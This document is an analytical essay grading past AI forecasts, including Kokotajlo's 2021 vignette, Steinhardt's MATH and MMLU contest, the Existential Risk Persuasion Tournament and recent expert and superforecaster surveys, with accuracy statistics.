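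The claim about chatbots' feelings is harder to grade. Kokotajlo expected companies to make chatbots deny having feelings at first, then stop because users found the denials boring. Flat denials did become less common, and Anthropic, for one, now works hard to shape its models' character. But chatbots have not settled on complaining that the system is rigged, as they do in the essay. Collier doubts that the market caused the change, since the developers of Claude and Grok seem to have acted on their own convictions. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

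When Kokotajlo misjudged how far AI would spread, he was usually too cautious. He told Collier that billions of people already used chatbots. Spicer also thought the essay underestimated AI capabilities. That was not obvious at first, because Kokotajlo admitted after ChatGPT's release that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public.

Grading claim by claim also ignores what the writer left out. Kokotajlo barely mentioned AI that writes software, apart from a "web dev" skill for making personal websites. Yet according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Anthropic's Claude Code "defined the era of coding agents". An essay that predicted this would have earned an extra hit, but the omission doesn't count against Kokotajlo.

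### "He got it all right"

When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his essay, but immediately added "Okay, not literally all" and listed the export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Alexander had helped to write and publicise AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge.

In grades published about six weeks earlier, Spicer judged 54% of the claims up to 2024 fully right, 26% partly right and 20% wrong. Alexander's list of exceptions omits the two claims Spicer considered furthest off, that the chip shortage would ease and that hype would fade. Alexander also placed the essay two years before ChatGPT, which overstates the gap and makes the forecast look slightly more impressive than it was.

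He then made a more modest claim, that a reader who didn't know the date might take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That fits the grades much better, at least for the technology. Cleo Nardo concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the technical forecasts held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Spicer had the same impression, but Nardo draws on Spicer's evaluation and the Asterisk interview, so the two judgments are not entirely independent.

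### Did insiders already expect this?

In 2025, a LessWrong reader asked whether the essay had been as bold as it looked. The reader thought AI 2027 was fairly ordinary, the default view among people who followed AI closely. Perhaps a much smaller group of well-informed people in 2021 would have thought the same of "What 2026 Looks Like". If so, Kokotajlo's advantage came from paying attention to language models before most people did, and it should shrink as more people follow them.

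Kokotajlo largely agreed. He recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the essay seemed about right, and that it was less surprising to them than to everyone else. But he didn't think this made the forecast less impressive. In his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions is to look at the right things when nobody else is, then extrapolate in fairly basic ways. He did this with computing costs, mostly following the projections of Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster.

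Spicer's marks give the objection some support. Kokotajlo's claims averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for correctness multiplied by difficulty. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average difficulty of what he got right, with partly right claims counted at half weight. This is about 2.4, or 2.5 with the corrected correctness average of 1.34, which lies between what most experts expected (2) and speculation in line with existing trends (3). Every claim that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The same calculation gives about 3.0 for Asimov, who was right less often but about somewhat harder things, and who was looking 36 years ahead on average. However, Spicer rated the difficulty in 2025, and predictions tend to look easier once they have come true.

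The insiders' reaction is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kokotajlo was recalling what acquaintances had told him years earlier, and it is much easier to agree with a finished story than to write one. Readers also approved of parts that turned out to be wrong. For example, one reader commenting on another posting of the essay, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), especially liked the discussion of propaganda, "which feels like an important model".

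A fairer test would use forecasts that other well-informed people wrote at the time. The vignettes that AI Impacts collected in 2021 are an obvious place to start, since their writers attempted the same task with similar information. Someone could grade them with Spicer's rubric, preferably without knowing who wrote which. If several did about as well as Kokotajlo's, his record would mostly reflect what informed people already believed. The test would also avoid the bias of grading forecasts that drew attention by coming true, as Arb's study was designed to do. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky explains that he chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein partly because they weren't famous merely for having been right. Kokotajlo's essay, by contrast, attracted graders after some of its predictions had come true.

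## Steinhardt's benchmark contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the same month Kokotajlo posted his essay, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest about AI. Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked for full probability distributions on numerical questions, which made it clear what the forecasters meant and how confident they were. Most of them badly underestimated how well language models would perform.

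### The questions and the first results

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two more questions were about computing power.

Steinhardt's group had helped create two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list. The best score on it was 6.9% when the contest opened. Computer science students given an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand scored between 40% and 90%. The other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small images altered to fool it.

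Ajeya Cotra calls the entrants superforecasters in *Language models surprised us* (2023), but the contest seems to have been open to anyone who signed up. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, funded the contest. The prizes totaled $30,000, with only $3,000 for the 2022 questions. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so an entrant could expect to win about $8 for each 2022 forecast.

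He published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*, in July 2022.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Position in the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | High, but inside the range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Low, but inside the range |

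A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would have about a 5% chance of missing two or more. But the same advances in language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are not fully independent.

Forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely by June 2022, but the actual score almost reached the 52% they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, DeepMind's model Chinchilla set the record. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), which introduced the model, notes that Chinchilla's score of 67.6% already beat the contest's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023.

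The size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Google's model Minerva, whose results appeared within about a day of the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although Minerva's developers mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had waited another week, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The crowd's original forecast for June 2023 was only 21%, so it would still have been too low a year later.

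Machine-learning researchers probably expected even less progress, but hardly any had written down their forecasts. In 2021, Steinhardt said that the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised him, and he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, and recalled someone calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These are one professor's impressions, so they are weak evidence about researchers in general.

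The people with the best competition records did badly too. Lifland, who led RAND's overall ranking, predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He came 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. Steinhardt paid Lifland's team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

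### The second year

Steinhardt responded with his own forecasts of the June 2023 scores, which he spent an hour on with his research group and published in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Metaculus had opened questions with the same resolution criteria, and Hypermind's forecasters could update their answers until mid-August 2022.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Score in June 2022 ("no change") | 50.3% | 67.5% |
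| Straight-line trend | 85% | about 82% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| **Actual score, June 2023** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The straight-line trend uses Steinhardt's estimates of past progress, which were 2.9 points a month on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU. Hypermind's medians were off by an average of 9.7 points, about the same as the trend (10.0) and much better than assuming no change (19.1). Steinhardt's medians were off by an average of 3.9 points.

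In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. He ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of himself because it was a little more optimistic and his larger error was underestimating MMLU. He ranks Hypermind last. It did well on MATH, with a narrow distribution that still contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution.

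Steinhardt describes both himself and Metaculus as well calibrated. He acknowledges that two results are too few to establish this, but they do make Hypermind's repeated misses look bad by comparison. He was also grading his own forecasts and was the judge in ambiguous cases on MATH, which he called "a bit sketchy". The final scores left little room for favouritism, but the rules did affect the MATH score. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. A better method of choosing among the model's answers would have added about 10 points, putting the score above everyone's median forecast, but it relied on training data that the rules excluded.

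Steinhardt improved the most between the two years, although his 2021 view was only a remark in a blog post. Hypermind's error on MATH shrank from 38 points to about 6, while its error on MMLU grew from 10 to 14. Metaculus wasn't part of the first comparison, so these results can't show whether it improved.

Steinhardt also published his reasoning. For MATH, he assumed that progress would continue at about 60% of its previous speed, which gave 71%. He then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as more training data and better selection among its answers, and estimated that the likely gains would also bring the score to about 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make any real progress. Finally, he raised his median from 71%, which was closer to the result, to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

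He later judged this reasoning "good but not great". Most of the improvements he had listed did happen, but he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as be larger. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models.

Steinhardt had thought researchers were worse forecasters than the crowd, but the second year's results reversed his view. He suggests two reasons for the change. His earlier impression, from 2022, was based on informal hallway conversations, and people take more care over a formal forecast. Researchers who choose to publish forecasts may also be better at it than their colleagues. It seemed to him that both groups in the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about the same benchmarks, did better than Hypermind but worse than Metaculus.

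These benchmarks are no longer very useful for measuring the best models. Sarma and colleagues note that these models cluster in the high 80s on MMLU. The models can also solve much harder problems than those in MATH.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters may have anchored on slow past progress. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and suggested that substantial progress would require new methods. One Hypermind participant thought the platform made the anchoring worse by displaying the current score, which could lead uninformed forecasters to predict values closer to it.

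The forecasters seem to have expected each benchmark to keep improving at a familiar pace. Forecasts made this way are too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. When progress on MATH slowed in 2023, the straight-line trend was 15 points too high. Staying too close to the current score explains the errors less well. It would have made the forecasts too low on every benchmark, because a record can only go up, but the crowd's forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10 was almost 4 points too high.

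Another explanation is that the distributions were too narrow. Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, and entrants couldn't combine, say, a 90% chance of slow progress with a 10% chance of a breakthrough. If this were the main problem, results would fall both above and below the forecast ranges, and the medians would be about right on average. But on the two language benchmarks, the medians were too low in both years.

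The limit probably made the MMLU forecasts somewhat worse. Lifland, who had complained about it in his notes at the time, gave a 40% chance that his 90% range would have contained the 2022 result if he had been free to widen it. On MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety's forecast was also much too cautious, even though the group used a tool with no such limit.

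Lifland's Metaculus record suggests that he tended to make his ranges too narrow outside the contest too. When he gave a yes/no event a probability close to 0% or 100%, he was almost always right. But on numerical questions, results landed in the extreme tails of his distributions more often than they should have. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on yes/no questions and still be overconfident about a benchmark score.

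The low prizes may have discouraged effort, but Samotsvety received far more money and was still surprised. Steinhardt's own forecasts in 2022 took only one group meeting. He later said the Hypermind entrants either weren't very good at AI questions or weren't trying hard, so it is unclear how much of the problem was pay and how much was knowledge.

The second year provides some evidence that knowledge mattered. Minerva did much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2% overall, so Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below what existing methods could probably achieve. He published this criticism about four weeks before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts, but Hypermind's final distribution was still far too low.

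Some of those forecasts may have been left over from 2021, as a commenter suggested. This could help explain the low median on MMLU, where the original forecast for 2023 was 63.4%. But old forecasts should have distorted the median even more on MATH, where the original forecast was 21%. Hypermind's updated median on MATH was fairly accurate.

Lifland gave a more specific explanation for his own mistake, saying he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. Minerva's developers trained an existing model on more mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. That last step alone added almost 17 points. Few people had tried to do well on MATH before, so nobody knew how much such methods would help.

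Lifland also thought he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores rise on new language benchmarks. The best score on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be furthest off when a benchmark is new and scores are low, and should improve once people have tried the obvious methods, a pattern that MATH followed closely.

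Hypermind's error on MMLU grew in the second year. The 86.4% score came from GPT-4, and Steinhardt attributes the gain mainly to scale. One contest participant declined to forecast MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So forecasters outside the AI companies were sometimes predicting when a company would announce something, as well as what researchers would discover.

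Open Philanthropy (2023), in a review of Metaculus forecasts that it had commissioned, mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions. That analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that the Metaculus community had expected more progress than occurred, so forecasters may not always underestimate AI. Lifland cited the analysis when a reader suggested that he should now expect human-level AI much sooner. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier findings. He moved his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from roughly 2060 to roughly 2050. He described this as an intuitive adjustment based on how surprised he was, and said he had no clear model of how a benchmark score should change such a date.

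## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt came to think that researchers might be better than generalists at forecasting AI, but his contest didn't compare the two groups directly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, by having superforecasters and domain experts answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock helps to run, held it from June to October 2022 and graded the first 38 questions in September 2025. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the groups tied overall, although the experts did better on AI.

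### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. A post Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps these numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
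2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

FRI counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) counts 59. Many questions asked about several years, and FRI probably counts each date as a separate question. All participants had to give probabilities for global catastrophes and human extinction. They also answered a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more.

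FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. That doesn't work for distant dates like 2100, so for those it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes an earlier test of this method in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Members of the public rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. The test used short-run questions, so it doesn't show that the method works for events 80 years away.

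The tournament also offered cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful, but few people changed their minds. Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' change is hard to interpret because many of them dropped out before the end. A commenter on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

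The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. Karger calls them a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that community. Only about 30 experts specialised in AI, and some of those may have known little about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, who were a small fraction of the total.

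### Four AI outcomes

Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, which Steinhardt's contest had also used, and QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

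| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, but the experts gave the actual outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Yet in a passage of its 2023 report that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, FRI found "little or no separation between the groups" in their forecasts of the three benchmarks for 2030. One possible explanation is that the two groups had similar medians but the experts gave more probability to very high scores, where the results fell.

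The size of the experts' lead depends on the scoring rule. For the Olympiad question, the scores are:

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) | Someone who said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.25 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −3.77 | −2.45 | −0.69 |

Both groups did terribly under the Brier score, though the experts did slightly better. The gap of 0.12 is about half the Brier penalty for a 50% forecast. Under the log score, the gap is 1.32, almost twice the log penalty for a 50% forecast. The superforecasters' Brier score was already so close to the maximum that a forecast of 0% would have raised it by only 0.045.

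The log score also measures how strongly the result favours the experts. They gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability, so someone who had considered the two groups equally reliable should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the outcomes as independent. General progress in language models contributed to all four, so the real evidence is much weaker.

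Another question about the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 seemed to be following the same pattern. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was about $65 million. Karger expected both to be too low, with the superforecasters further off.

### Why the groups tied overall

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart across all 38 questions. This is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, so the experts weren't disadvantaged by unfamiliar subjects.

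Part of the explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose one group gives such an event a 1% chance and the other gives it 5%. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so the question hardly separates them. If the four AI outcomes are treated as yes/no events, the experts' average Brier score on them was better by about 0.24. If the groups had tied on the other 34 questions, that lead would have shrunk to about 0.025 across all 38. FRI's measure is in standard deviations, so this only illustrates how the other questions can dilute a large difference on AI.

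The superforecasters also did better on some climate questions, though both groups were much too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' was 600,000.

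In these examples, superforecasters expected less from new technology than experts did. That made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The tie therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks might well have put the experts ahead. FRI's later panel on AI progress is better suited to measuring differences in skill at forecasting AI.

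The number of participants also limits what we can conclude from the tie. With groups of 89 and 80, their average scores would have to differ by about 0.3 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. The real threshold is probably higher, because most people skipped some questions and only some of the experts were specialists on any given topic. The results are evidence against a large overall difference between the groups, but the tournament could easily have missed a modest one.

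### Simple rules and the median forecast

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

FRI attributes the baselines' success partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. For a question about whether a rare catastrophe will happen within two years, "no change" will usually be right, and a forecaster who allows even a small chance of it will then score slightly worse. The same rule would have predicted AI benchmark scores poorly, because they rose quickly. The result therefore shows that forecasting skill helped less on these questions than the comparison with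 the public might suggest, but not that simple rules beat people at forecasting AI.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

Taking the median improves accuracy when some people guess too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel, but it can't correct a mistake that most people share. On direct air capture, for instance, both groups' medians were more than 30 times the actual figure, so no weighted average of the two would have been close.

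### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, which FRI defined to include reducing the population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. If the people whose forecasts for 2024 were more accurate had consistently leaned towards one group's estimates, that would have been some reason to take those estimates more seriously.

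The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

Karger had predicted this in his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He expected "muddled" results, with each group more accurate on some questions and the experts perhaps more accurate on AI. He also expected little connection between accuracy and concern about risk. He had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar.

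That similarity makes the missing correlation much less surprising. If worried and unworried people make the same forecasts for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which group is more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper takes this as a sign that people look for evidence that supports their views when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. Another explanation is that the two sides agree about the next few years and disagree about what powerful AI would do later.

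A weak relationship could still exist despite the near-zero correlations. Even if the analysis included all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Measured accuracy also includes luck. If luck accounted for half the variation in accuracy between participants, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is below that threshold.

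The risk estimates may be unreliable too. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their probabilities, and their median fell to 1 in 30 million. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Superforecasters and experts are presumably more used to small probabilities, but as of the 2024 interview FRI had not tried the experiment on them.

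FRI's earlier results had seemed to favour the less worried participants, because the people who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, which could simply be because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. The 2025 grades are based on real outcomes and show no similar advantage for people with low estimates.

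### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%) if he doesn't. The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be even weaker evidence about which group judges catastrophic risk better, because both were almost certain that there wouldn't be one. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% and AI experts at 0.35%.

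The economic questions could be more useful because they are closer to the main disagreement than benchmark scores are. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2–3%. Further questions on hydrogen and carbon capture will test whether the progress the experts expected in climate technology is just arriving later than they forecast.

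A longer record will reduce the role of luck in the accuracy scores and let FRI check whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight. The number of participants won't grow, though, so weak correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk will remain hard to detect.

Even a clear result might not settle the argument about AI risk. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk and asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to Karger, the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. They expected the answer to the best question they found to narrow that gap by only about one point.

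## Surveys of forecasters for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about 2030 can't be graded for several years, so some organisers now also ask about the next twelve months. In December 2024, before the tournament's first questions had been graded, the website AI Digest was running a survey on the state of AI at the end of 2025. A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts and superforecasters since June 2025, and events have already made some of its forecasts out of date.

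### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey had 421 respondents, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Those views are common among people who work on AI safety but not elsewhere, so the results don't show what AI researchers in general expected.

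In five questions, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
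| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were off by an average of 10 points. Assuming no change from the scores after o3 would have been off by an average of 30 points. The median forecast was too high on one benchmark, unlike the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, which were too low on both language benchmarks two years running.

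The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two and was almost exactly right.

Respondents made their largest error on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents knew that companies were competing for high scores, so they expected the benchmark to be nearly solved. Epoch AI finds those arguments reasonable and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%.

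Some outcomes are less exact than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench result came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores aren't fully comparable.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so the question about it had no result.

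Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise truly new biological and chemical threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level in this category by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

### The revenue miss

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate on revenue. Their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, which in a fast-growing company is much higher than the total for the year. Some respondents may have confused the two, but Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the total for the year.

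A bigger problem was the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The December figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, but revenue grew to about 4.8 times the corrected figure. The outdated figure and the underestimate of growth each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the underestimate of growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple.

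The forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue. Five related benchmarks are too few to show that respondents were well calibrated, but the 58% suggests that their revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

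### Short and long timelines

In this survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting the next year than those who expected it later. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with 0.059 for the later group, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Better predictions from the first group might have suggested that they understood the technology better.

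People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI later predicted the benchmarks just as well, which is a good reason not to draw that conclusion.

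Three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. These are good results, though they cover only staff who agreed to be named. Lifland stayed anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work). The survey closed on 25 January 2026. No interim results seem to be public.

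### The expert panel's early results

FRI designed LEAP to run for three years. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys in which experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel therefore has a much better chance than FRI's 2022 tournament of detecting differences in skill.

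So far, experts' forecasts seem to differ little by field. In the first three surveys, FRI compared each pair of expert groups on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of cases, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry.

One early test was LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

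The set had only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. A lucky result is more likely when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but by less than the headline gap.

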